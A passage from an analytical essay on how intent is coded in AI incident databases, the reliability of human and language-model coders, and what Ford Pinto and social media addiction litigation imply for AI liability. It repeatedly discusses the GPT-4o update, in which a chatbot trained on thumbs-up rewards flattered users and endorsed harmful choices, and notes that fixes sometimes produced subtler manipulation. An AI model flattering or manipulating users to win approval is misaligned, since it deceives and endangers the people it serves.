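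Jiao and colleagues also allowed only one main failure per incident, and told coders to choose the one closest to the harm. This rule helps coders agree, but in mixed cases they will tend to record the model's behaviour rather than the earlier decision that produced it. For GPT-4o, the flattery was closer to any injury than the thumbs-up reward was. One category, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", avoids the problem by combining something a user does with something a company does, so two coders can both choose it while disagreeing completely about who was responsible.

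Bieringer and colleagues' human scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and came from three people tagging five incidents. The three disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. The taxonomy's intent field records an attacker's malicious intent, partly to confirm that the event belongs in the taxonomy. Agreement on that field would reveal little about harms that come from both design choices and unplanned model behaviour, because a company that rewards its model for winning approval isn't attacking it.

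### The unused records of CSET's annotators

CSET's incident classifications may be the best existing data for measuring agreement on intent. Under CSET's 2023 scheme, two annotators independently classified every incident, and the AI Incident Database lists individual annotators' classifications as separate taxonomies. The database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page has the same fields as the Annotator 1 page, including the incident number and whether someone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to do the harm. A researcher with both sets of answers could match them by incident number and calculate kappa for the intent question.

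Neither page gives an agreement figure. Paeth and colleagues discuss the variation between CSET's annotators without quantifying it. They report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation but couldn't remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

Anyone who calculates how often the annotators agreed should check whether their answers were recorded before or after peer review. CSET had annotations reviewed before publication, so if annotators changed their answers after the review, the published records would overstate how often they had agreed independently. The remedy for disagreement may also depend on the type of incident. If most disagreements are about scammers using ordinary tools, where the scheme's question and its definition conflict, CSET could fix much of the problem by rewriting one sentence. Better wording might not be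 enough if most are about companies that ignored a risk.

### Language models as coders

Mengesha and colleagues treated a language model as one more rater and compared it with individual people, which is a fairer comparison than MIT's. On whether an incident fully matched the description, the model's mean kappa with people was 0.69 for self-driving vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, both higher than the agreement between people.

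For the vehicles, the model was good at recognising the right kind of system but, despite the overall match, poor at judging whether the specified harm had occurred. Its kappa on that judgement was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues are cautious about the whole comparison because they had only three or four human raters per topic and ran one model once. They also suspect that a perfect score between the model and one person came from labels leaking during the rating.

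Other results are less favourable to models. When Bieringer and colleagues tried ChatGPT on their taxonomy, its overlap with human coders was only about 0.55, and they recommend using language models only to support human coders. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident. Its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is respectable but below the reference level they had set. This figure may be too high, because the researchers began by judging whether they agreed with the model's answers, which may have influenced their own.

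In the workplace study, the model's main error was to name tasks that were plausible but didn't fit the sector where the incident had happened. This is worrying for intent coding because news reports rarely reveal what a company expected, so a model that fills gaps with plausible guesses could easily supply a motive. This might be one reason the model that coded the AI Incident Database used "Other" for intent in only about 1% of incidents. A simple test would be to remove everything about intent from a set of reports and see how often the model still codes them as "intentional" or "unintentional".

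A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. MIT tested this by running each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same classification 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The test is useful because a coder that gives different answers for the same incident can't be right every time. But consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that classified every incident as "unintentional" would score 100%. Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

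### When coders agree on the wrong answer

Reliability is whether coders give the same answer, while validity is whether that answer correctly describes what the category is supposed to capture. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which is about AI in education, points out that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. If they all overlook pupils who are engaged but quiet, their labels will be consistent, and an AI system trained on those labels will overlook the same pupils.

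*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy of failures in measuring AI systems. The author and an engineer from Meta separately classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. In two of the incidents, a model invented legal advice or citations. One category fitted the cause, the model's invention, and another fitted the consequence, legal liability, and both coders chose the consequence. The paper treats such matches as strong evidence that the categories are clear. They show that the two coders thought alike, but kappa would also have been 1.00 if both had chosen the cause.

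Coders can deliberately produce this kind of agreement by adopting a default rule. In the example of 100 incidents, suppose the two coders adopt a rule like Hoffmann's and count an incident as unintentional unless there is clear evidence of intent. If they then code all eight disputed incidents as unintentional, agreement rises from 92% to 100% and kappa from 0.29 to 1, even though they have learned nothing new about those incidents.

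Hospitals have used such rules for much longer. When a patient arrives with a gunshot wound, a records coder reads the clinicians' notes and enters the intent as assault, accident, self-harm, police action or undetermined. In *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding at 3 US Hospitals*, Miller, Azrael and colleagues (2022) reread the notes for 1,227 patients and judged the intent themselves. The hospitals' coders had recorded 28% of the cases the researchers judged to be assaults as accidents.

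American coding guidelines make this mistake likely. Coders must record an injury as accidental when the intent is unknown or unspecified, and may use "undetermined" only when the notes state that nobody can determine the intent. So if a doctor writes only "gunshot wound to the leg", the hospital records an accident. Suppose a hospital treats 100 people shot in assaults and 20 shot by accident, and records 28% of the assaults as accidents. It will report 48 accidents, 28 of which were assaults. Two coders who follow the rule could agree on every patient, so a reliability test wouldn't reveal the problem. Miller and colleagues found it because they compared the codes with fuller evidence.

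Errors in coding AI incidents probably run in the same direction. Like the hospital coder, someone coding an AI incident works from another person's brief account, and Hoffmann's rule likewise classes an incident as "unintentional" when evidence is missing. The 28% figure can't be applied to AI incidents, because it depends on how these particular hospitals wrote and coded their notes.

Intent is also easier to check in shootings. A patient often knows whether somebody shot them on purpose and may tell a doctor, who records it. A ChatGPT user can't know what OpenAI's staff expected from an update. Even with complete records, there might not be one correct intent code for the update if staff expected different things.

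Researchers could still run a similar check on AI incidents. They could choose cases where a lawsuit or investigation later made internal documents public, then ask one group of coders to classify each incident from the first week's news and a second group to classify it from the documents. The GPT-4o update would be a reasonable case, since the early complaints were about silly flattery and the reporting on staff warnings came months later. The comparison would show how often early codes are wrong and in which direction, though cases that reach court are probably not typical.

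### Harmful side effects and the word "intentionally"

People can have all the facts and still disagree about intent. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), for which he questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment.

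Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories. This tendency to see bad side effects as more intentional than good ones is called the Knobe effect.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how reliable untrained coders would be. The story states exactly what the chairman knew and wanted, but two people picked at random from the first group would still give the same answer only about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Much of the disagreement must therefore come from what people mean by "intentionally". More evidence wouldn't remove that disagreement, but a written definition might.

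Philosophers disagree about why the effect occurs. Knobe argues that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily decide whether an act was intentional. Adams and Steadman (2004) argue instead that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, and calling it unintentional would seem to excuse him. On either account, an intent code in a database may partly reflect the coder's disapproval.

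Training may not remove the effect. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave similar stories to professional judges. The judges were also influenced by whether the outcome was good or bad, and were more inclined to call it intentional the worse it was. If incident coders behave the same way, they will be more likely to call the GPT-4o update intentional after reading about a death than after reading about a soggy cereal cafe, even though OpenAI made the same decisions in both cases.

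The chairman's story closely resembles engagement optimisation, because in both a company pursues an ordinary commercial goal and someone suffers a side effect. The important difference is that the chairman knew what would happen, whereas in most AI incidents it is disputed whether the company knew.

The 82% were right under the MIT taxonomy, because the chairman expected the harm, but wrong under CSET's 2023 scheme, because he didn't set up the programme to damage anything. Coders who rely on the everyday meaning of "intentional" will therefore do well under the MIT taxonomy and badly under CSET's scheme, though they may agree with each other under both. Language models could have picked up the same habit from human writing.

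A default rule lowers the count of intentional harms when evidence is missing, while the Knobe effect may raise it when a report is vivid and coders disapprove of the company. These errors could partly cancel out in the totals and still leave many individual incidents with the wrong code. Researchers could measure the effect of disapproval by giving coders two versions of a report in which the company knew and did the same things and only the severity of the user's injury differed. Any difference in the intent codes would then have to come from the injury.

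## The Ford Pinto case: how product law treats a harm the maker did not want

Coders have to enter something for intent, however little they know about it, but a jury deciding whether a company must pay for an injury often doesn't need to consider intent unless the injured person asks for punitive damages. The best-known American example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Nobody at Ford wanted anyone to burn, but there was evidence that its managers knew the tank had leaked in crash tests.

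### The fuel tank and the crash tests

On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with a passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A faulty carburettor made the engine stall in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit them from behind, and flames filled the Pinto. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns.

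These facts come from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal's decision on Ford's appeal. Because Ford had lost at trial, the judges resolved conflicts in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs, so their account is probably harder on Ford than a neutral history would be.

Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. It rushed the project, and styling determined much of the engineering, including the position of the fuel tank. The tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In front of it was a row of exposed bolt heads. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the impact punctured the tank. A proposed federal rule would have required cars to withstand a 20-mile-per-hour crash without significant fuel leakage. The Pinto couldn't meet it as designed, but one with two extra beams in its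 rear structure passed.

| Possible fix | Cost per car |
| --- | --- |
| Smooth axle housing without exposed bolts | $2.10 |
| Shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Reinforced rear structure | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank above the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

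The reinforced structure, smooth axle, stronger bumper and extra crush space would have cost $15.30 in total. They would have kept the tank safe if a car like the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

Harley Copp, a former executive who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap fixes but went ahead with the car to save money. Other evidence supported him. At an April 1971 meeting, for example, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying fuel-system improvements.

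The jury awarded Grimshaw, the passenger who survived, about $2.5 million in compensation and, because of Ford's state of mind, $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive award excessive and ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million instead, and the appeal judges upheld that decision. The family of Gray, the driver who died, received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because California didn't allow them when relatives sued over a death.

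### Two tests for a design defect

If one car leaves the factory with a cracked fuel tank, a jury can compare it with the others. A jury can't do this for a design defect, because every car has it. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for design defects. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts.

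Under the consumer-expectations test, the injured person has to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. "Intended" here refers to the use, not the harm.

Under the risk-benefit test, the injured person has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. The court put this burden on makers because they have most of the technical information.

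If a $10 fix to each of two million cars would save 40 lives, it costs $500,000 per life saved. A juror who values a life at $5 million would consider that worth spending, but one who values a life at $200,000 would not. California's standard jury instruction lists the factors to consider but gives no weights or dollar values for them.

Under either test, jurors don't have to consider what the maker wanted, knew or expected, because they are judging the product rather than the company's conduct.

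Grimshaw's jury used only the consumer-expectations test, because *Barker* came out just about two weeks before the case went to the jury. Ford complained about this on appeal, but the California Court of Appeal pointed out that the risk-benefit test would have required Ford to prove that its design was worth the danger. In a 1994 case against General Motors, the state's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety users can judge from everyday experience. People may have firm expectations about whether a chatbot should praise someone for stopping heart medication, but few know how safe a model's training could be.

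Other American courts can be less generous to injured people. The Third Restatement, an influential 1998 summary of product law, requires the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, with a possible exception for very dangerous products of little social value. *A Voice of Reason* (Page, 2002) describes a compromise proposed by the law professor Gary Schwartz. The injured person would offer some evidence of an alternative, and the maker would then have to justify rejecting it. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Schwartz that they preferred to present an alternative anyway because it makes a better story for the jury, so the choice of rule may make little difference in practice.

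### When the maker's state of mind matters

Grimshaw also sued Ford for negligence. That claim requires a foreseeable risk, but the company need not have foreseen it, so a company that never considered an obvious risk is also negligent.

By contrast, California allowed punitive damages for "malice", which Ford argued meant wanting to injure somebody. The appeal judges held that malice also covers conscious disregard, which means going ahead despite knowing that the conduct will probably injure others. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court had already held that drunk driving could qualify, even though drunk drivers rarely want to hit anyone. A maker can therefore owe punitive damages for a harm it aimed at, foresaw or disregarded, but not for one it didn't foresee.

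Ford also objected to the trial judge telling the jury to consider disregard of "possible results". Almost any product could be safer, so almost every designer knowingly accepts some possible injury. The appeal judges agreed that "probable" was more accurate, but let the verdict stand because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain.

The judges wrote of probable injury to members of the consuming public, which suggests they meant customers as a group. If so, a product with hundreds of millions of users can easily meet the requirement of probable injury, and the dispute will mostly be about what the company knew. In 1987, California's legislature made punitive damages harder to win by requiring the injured person to prove malice with clear and convincing evidence, and by adding that conscious disregard must be "despicable".

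The malice must also belong to someone with authority over company policy. The judges thought it did, because two Ford vice presidents who helped decide that policy had known about the crash tests. Two engineers had also known, but told Copp they were powerless to change the design. The taxonomies leave open whose expectations count when staff disagree, and this rule provides an answer. If OpenAI's Model Behavior team knew that HH was sycophantic but the people who approved its release did not, the team's knowledge would not be enough unless one of its members had such authority.

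Anyone who sees petrol leaking in a crash test understands the danger, but even a manager who knew about the flattery might not have known that it would probably injure someone.

### The memo about the price of a life

Many people know the Pinto case because of a memo that looks like proof Ford expected people to burn and decided to let them. The memo put the cost of a safety change at $137 million and its benefit at $49.5 million, counting each life saved as $200,000. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because they were unprofitable according to an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a price on human life.

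Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not rear-end crashes. As Page recounts, Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule on such leaks. It covered every vehicle the rule would affect, not just the Pinto, and the $200,000 figure came from the regulator. The memo didn't account for what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits, according to *About auto litigation* (1999), an essay on Overlawyered, a website hostile to trial lawyers. It did not directly influence Grimshaw's jury, because the trial judge had excluded it from evidence.

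This correction doesn't clear Ford. Schwartz still thought a reasonable person could fault the company for leaving out safety features that would have cost $9 per car. The jury had also seen the report from the April 1971 meeting, which is less shocking but much better evidence of what managers knew about the fuel system.

The Pinto's safety record is also less clear than either side has made it sound. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on blame and risk, cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos and 7.3 per million small cars in general. But those figures cover all types of crash, and for rear-end crashes with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is flawed too, because it included Volkswagen Beetles, which didn't have their fuel tank at the back, and later Pintos that Ford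 had improved.

Before treating a document as evidence of intent, a lawyer or coder should check who it was for and which product and risk it was about. Some quotations in the lawsuits against OpenAI fail this check. The remark about "shiny products", for example, wasn't about sycophancy.

Schwartz also noticed that the risk-benefit test encourages companies to weigh safety against cost, while juries punish companies they catch doing so. Defence lawyers told him that they avoided any hint that money had influenced a design. An AI company that carefully estimated how many people a more engaging model would harm, then released it because the benefits seemed greater, might create the best evidence of its own malice. If it never made the estimate, it could still be negligent, but malice would be harder to prove. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), similarly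 expects liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

### Which part of a trained model is the design

Several parts of a trained model, and of the process that produces it, could count as its design. The table uses the GPT-4o update as an example.

| What counts as the design | Possible alternative | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward | Give less weight to thumbs-up clicks, or penalise agreement with false beliefs | The developer has to retrain the model to see what changes |
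| The weights | Release an earlier version | GG was also sycophantic, and older versions were worse at mathematics, science and coding |
| The system prompt | Add the instructions that OpenAI wrote on 27 April | They reduced the flattery but may not have removed it |
| The interface and safeguards | Refuse firmly when a user talks about self-harm | A refusal may put off someone who needs to talk |
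| The tests before release | Test for sycophancy | A test changes nothing unless the company acts on the result |

Plaintiffs already propose firm refusals as a safer design, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which gives the defence lawyers' view.

What an injured person has to prove depends on what counts as the design. If the design is the whole released model, the flattery is part of it, and the person has to connect the flattery to the injury. If the design is the thumbs-up reward, the person must also show that the reward contributed to the flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the retraining experiment that could test this. In California, however, the lack of evidence could later count against OpenAI, because once the person has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

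Developers can't write safer weights by hand, but they can still produce an alternative design. They can change the reward, retrain the model and measure how often it flatters people, much as Ford's engineers added beams to a Pinto and crashed it again. Unlike adding beams, retraining can change many behaviours at once. A less flattering model might also be less helpful, or it might learn subtler manipulation, as happened with some of the fixes Williams and colleagues tried. A jury using the risk-benefit test could count such effects as drawbacks of the alternative.

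### Should emergent behaviour count as a design defect?

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks design-defect law is often a poor fit for AI. The main stage of training is an automated search, so in his view a model's weights are "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a system prompt telling the model to please users is a design choice. But if the prompt is fine and the developer tests too little and releases a model with a hidden bad tendency, asking jurors about an "alternative design" would probably confuse them, since the complaint is about the testing. He prefers negligence, because jurors can assess training, testing, monitoring and release together. It also covers models that a company uses internally and never sells, which product liability generally doesn't.

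Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability can deal with systems that learn and change. She would let injured people base their claims on choices such as how developers clean the training data or test the model. Ramakrishnan agrees that they could, but worries that jurors would misjudge the importance of those choices if they had to treat them as features of a finished product. There is also a dispute over whether software is a product. An article in Lawfare argues that courts should decide this from the principles behind product liability, not from whether software is tangible.

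The National Law Review predicts that developers will object more broadly that the analysis can't apply to language models, because no identifiable piece of programming produces a particular reply. This objection seems weak, because nobody at Ford specified the hole in Gray's fuel tank either. The hole resulted from the position of the tank, the exposed bolts, the weak rear structure and the force of the Galaxie's impact, and the jury could still find the design defective. An injured person has to show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, but doesn't have to identify a faulty line of code.

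The objection is stronger when the behaviour was a real surprise, but whether it succeeds depends on the court. The California Supreme Court suggested that jurors could judge a design's risks with hindsight, so even an unforeseeable tendency could make a model defective. The Third Restatement counts only foreseeable risks. By April 2025, researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years, so it would probably count as a risk under both approaches.

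Negligence claims are difficult too, because the injured person must show that the careless part of the company's conduct caused the harm. If the complaint is that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, the company could reply that a bad result might not have stopped the release, since its testers' doubts didn't. That defence might work, though it would embarrass the company. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability partly because such causal links are hard to prove.

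Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He would also let jurors infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if that behaviour closely resembled a serious human wrong or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect. Under this rule, the man who stopped taking his heart medication might get his case to a jury with little more than his chat log and medical records. Ramakrishnan is even open to strict liability for a narrow group of extreme behaviours, such as validating a user's obviously psychotic delusions.

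In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that intent could also return to strict liability through the definition of a malfunction. He leads an American Law Institute project on AI liability, and the institute's Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. An airbag's maker intends it to open under specified conditions, so a passenger may be hurt even though the airbag did not malfunction. But the developer of an AI safety measure often intends the safe outcome itself, such as "do not crash". Every failure then counts as a malfunction, however careful the developer was, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

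OpenAI's Model Spec is a possible example, because it instructed the model not to be sycophantic. If that instruction counts as the company's evident intent, OpenAI could be strictly liable for the model's sycophancy because the company had tried to prevent it. A company that had never written such a rule would be safer from this kind of claim.

Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expected, given an adequate warning. This would remove the penalty for trying, but it might let companies protect themselves by lowering people's expectations. The California Supreme Court added the risk-benefit test partly because a product can be as safe as people expect and still be needlessly dangerous. It cited an earlier case in which a jury could find a power mower defective even though anyone could see its unguarded hole. Similarly, a jury could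 find a chatbot defective even if it carried a notice that it may flatter its users.

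## The social media addiction trials: engagement features as a design fault

Juries in lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media have begun to decide whether engagement optimisation can make a company liable. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms and had harmed a young woman who used them as a child. The platforms' ranking systems, which learn what to show each person, are the closest parallel to a chatbot that learned to flatter. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of those systems, so it is a less direct precedent than it first appears.

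### The K.G.M. verdict

The plaintiff, Kaley G.M. (K.G.M. in court papers), was 20 at the time of the verdict. She said social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health problems, according to Fortune (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. Her lawsuit was the first test case for thousands of similar ones.

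Her remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn, so the jurors didn't apply either of California's tests for a design defect. The table condenses the questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, which match those on the *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. The last row comes from a separate *Verdict Form* on damages.

| Question | State of mind needed for a yes |
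| --- | --- |
| Was the company negligent in the design or operation of its platform? | None, only less care than a reasonable company would take |
| Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | None |
| Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors? | Knowledge, or a failure to notice what a reasonable company would have noticed |
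| Did it fail to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given, and was that a substantial factor in the harm? | None beyond the previous row |
| Is there clear and convincing evidence that it acted with malice, oppression or fraud? | For malice, at least conscious disregard |

The jury answered yes to every question about both companies. Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on each question about negligence and warnings, one more than California requires in a civil case. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. These sums are trivial for both companies, but the total could be large if thousands of other plaintiffs won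 similar amounts.

Only the question about malice distinguishes a company that knew of the danger from one that should have known. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the award of punitive damages. According to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, she found substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. In terms of the four relations to a harm, Meta disregarded the harm but did not aim at it. Kuhl could uphold the jury's finding without agreeing with it, because she was deciding only whether the evidence could support it.

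Press reports made the verdict sound more specific than it was. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, wrote that the jury had decided the companies designed their platforms "to hook young users without concern for their well being". But the jurors were not asked whether either company wanted to hook anyone. They were also not asked about any particular feature, so a juror who blamed endless scrolling and one who blamed weak age checks could both have voted yes.

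The form listed only Meta and YouTube, and their shares had to add up to 100%. It had no line for TikTok, Snap or anything in K.G.M.'s home life, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her problems.

Both companies appealed in July 2026. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, so the appeal will matter more to later cases than the trial did.

### Features the companies built and content that users posted

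Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. If a stranger's video about dieting harms a teenager, she usually can't sue the platform for publishing it. K.G.M. therefore had to show that she was harmed by features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, which never reaches the end of a page, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

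Kuhl first accepted this distinction in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Meta later argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl replied in a pretrial ruling (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) that a feature can still be a cause of harm when it drives someone to keep watching harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction, and Kuhl found this was enough evidence for a jury to consider. At the trial, Kuhl repeatedly told jurors not to hold the content against the companies, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

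Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) disputes the distinction between design and content with a thought experiment. It argues that nobody would become addicted to Instagram if it kept all its features but every post were a video of paint drying, so the features must be harmless without the content. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor and long-time supporter of Section 230, argues that if plaintiffs can get round Section 230 by complaining about design, they will always do so.

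Goldman's worry is serious, but the paint example shows only that content is necessary for the harm, not that the features add nothing. A better experiment would keep the videos the same and remove the infinite scroll and autoplay. If teenagers then stopped sooner and slept better, that would show the features had contributed.

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge handling school districts' claims against many of the same companies, took a different view of which design features could support liability. One district, in rural Kentucky, said it had to cope with pupils' compulsive use of the platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists weak parental controls, weak age checks and obstacles to deleting an account as alleged defects that could support the claims. It excludes endless feeds, the timing of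 notifications and the "use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement".

A jury in Los Angeles could consider claims over infinite scroll, but the feature could not support a similar claim before a federal judge in the same state. The federal list of alleged defects that can support a claim includes missing safeguards but omits much of what makes the platforms hard to put down. This is like letting the jury in the Pinto case consider the lack of a shield but not the position of the fuel tank.

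At an earlier stage, Gonzalez Rogers had declined to hold that Section 230 bars claims for failing to warn of "known risks of addiction" from any feature. A plaintiff who can't sue over an excluded feature, such as a ranking algorithm, might therefore still sue because the company knew the feature was addictive and didn't warn about it. This makes evidence of what the company knew more important.

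### How ranking systems learn what to show

Programmers specify infinite scroll, and it does what they specified. Ranking is different. In a simplified version, the system scores each post for a particular user as

$$\text{score} = w_1 m + w_2 s$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes the system predicts the user will watch and $s$ is the predicted chance that the user will share the post. The company chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the system learns to make the predictions from people's past behaviour.

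Suppose the system gives a weight of 1 to predicted minutes watched and 2 to the predicted chance of sharing. For one anxious 14-year-old, it predicts half a minute and a 10% chance of sharing for a puppy video, which scores 0.7. For a video about extreme dieting, it predicts a minute and a half and a 5% chance of sharing, which scores 1.6. She gets the dieting video, and probably more like it tomorrow. People at the company chose the objective and a trained system found a way to meet it, but nobody decided to show dieting videos to anxious girls. The same thing happened at OpenAI, where nobody wrote an instruction to praise the soggy cereal cafe.

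K.G.M.'s lawyers presented ranking as part of the design. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* summarises their argument as a claim that recommendation systems continuously selected material intended to hold her attention. On this account, the intention belongs to whoever set the objective, and the learned choice of a particular video counts as carrying out a deliberate plan.

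Meta presented ranking as publishing, arguing that K.G.M.'s claims targeted "its choices about how to organize and present third-party speech" and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Meta (2025) made a similar argument in a complaint against a California law that restricts personalised feeds. Google likewise said part of the dispute was about "curated" feeds.

If Meta calls every feed its own expression, it will struggle to deny intent later by saying that the system picked the dieting videos. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since an editor can set a policy without foreseeing every page it produces. But a federal appeals court has already used the free-speech argument against a platform. *Beyond the warning label* (Garcia, 2026) discusses *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which TikTok's algorithm recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl,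 who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

Meta asked Kuhl to rule that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred any claim over recommended content. She refused without settling the question, because California procedure doesn't allow a party to seek judgment on only part of a claim. On free speech, she reasoned that the addictive features affect people "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". That describes infinite scroll well but ranking badly, because a ranking system works by telling one piece of content from another. The experiment of keeping the videos the same also fails for ranking, since a change to the ranking changes which videos people see.

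Gonzalez Rogers excluded ranking altogether as a basis for the school districts' design claims. So neither ruling decides whether a company is responsible for what a system learned while pursuing the company's objective. An appeal court may have to decide that if it thinks the jury could have relied on ranking.

### Internal documents as evidence of knowledge

Kuhl's jury heard from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. K.G.M.'s lawyers used company documents and witnesses to show what the companies knew, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The federal order quotes several such documents from the school districts' case. Because the companies were asking to win without a trial, Gonzalez Rogers had to read the evidence in the school district's favour.

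| Company | Document or testimony | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2015 | After hearing from teenagers, an employee wrote that the product should suit "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk in the middle of Chemistry" | Staff wanted use during lessons |
| Snap | New friendships rose at the start of the school year, giving "a tailwind for engagement" for the rest of it | Staff tracked school terms as a source of growth |
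| YouTube, 2013 | Staff examined the spread of phones and tablets among very young children, and the idea of assigning videos as homework | Staff were interested in children and schools as a market |
| TikTok | After children under 13 said on a parent-teacher panel that they had lied about their age, executives wanted a quick review so that they could talk to the organisers | Executives knew that some children got past the age check |

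The documents are much better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they knew about harm. Most show staff trying to increase use by young people, and none mentions anxiety or depression. The TikTok testimony comes closest to showing that a company knew of a danger, because it concerns a specific weakness that the company could have fixed.

How much the Meta message proves depends on which harm the plaintiff alleges. A school district complains that phones disrupt lessons. A pupil who looks at a phone in chemistry is not listening to the teacher, so the disruption is almost part of the goal, much as harm to rival sellers is part of rigging a search ranking. For a teenager who became depressed, the same message shows only that Meta wanted her attention. Her lawyers would need other evidence, such as internal research on users' health, to show that the company knew that holding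 her attention was harming her.

These records are also unusually accessible. Gonzalez Rogers said she generally declines to keep business information secret in documents more than three years old. Someone coding social media incidents could now use the companies' own words to check some of their intentions, which is rarely possible for chatbot incidents.

### How the companies explained the harm

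Meta told reporters that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). At the trial, the two sides disputed whether the platforms' design or other factors in K.G.M.'s life had caused her harm, according to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026). Meta's point is scientifically reasonable, and one woman's history can't show how much social media harms teenagers in general. But it has limited force as a legal defence, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only or even the main cause.

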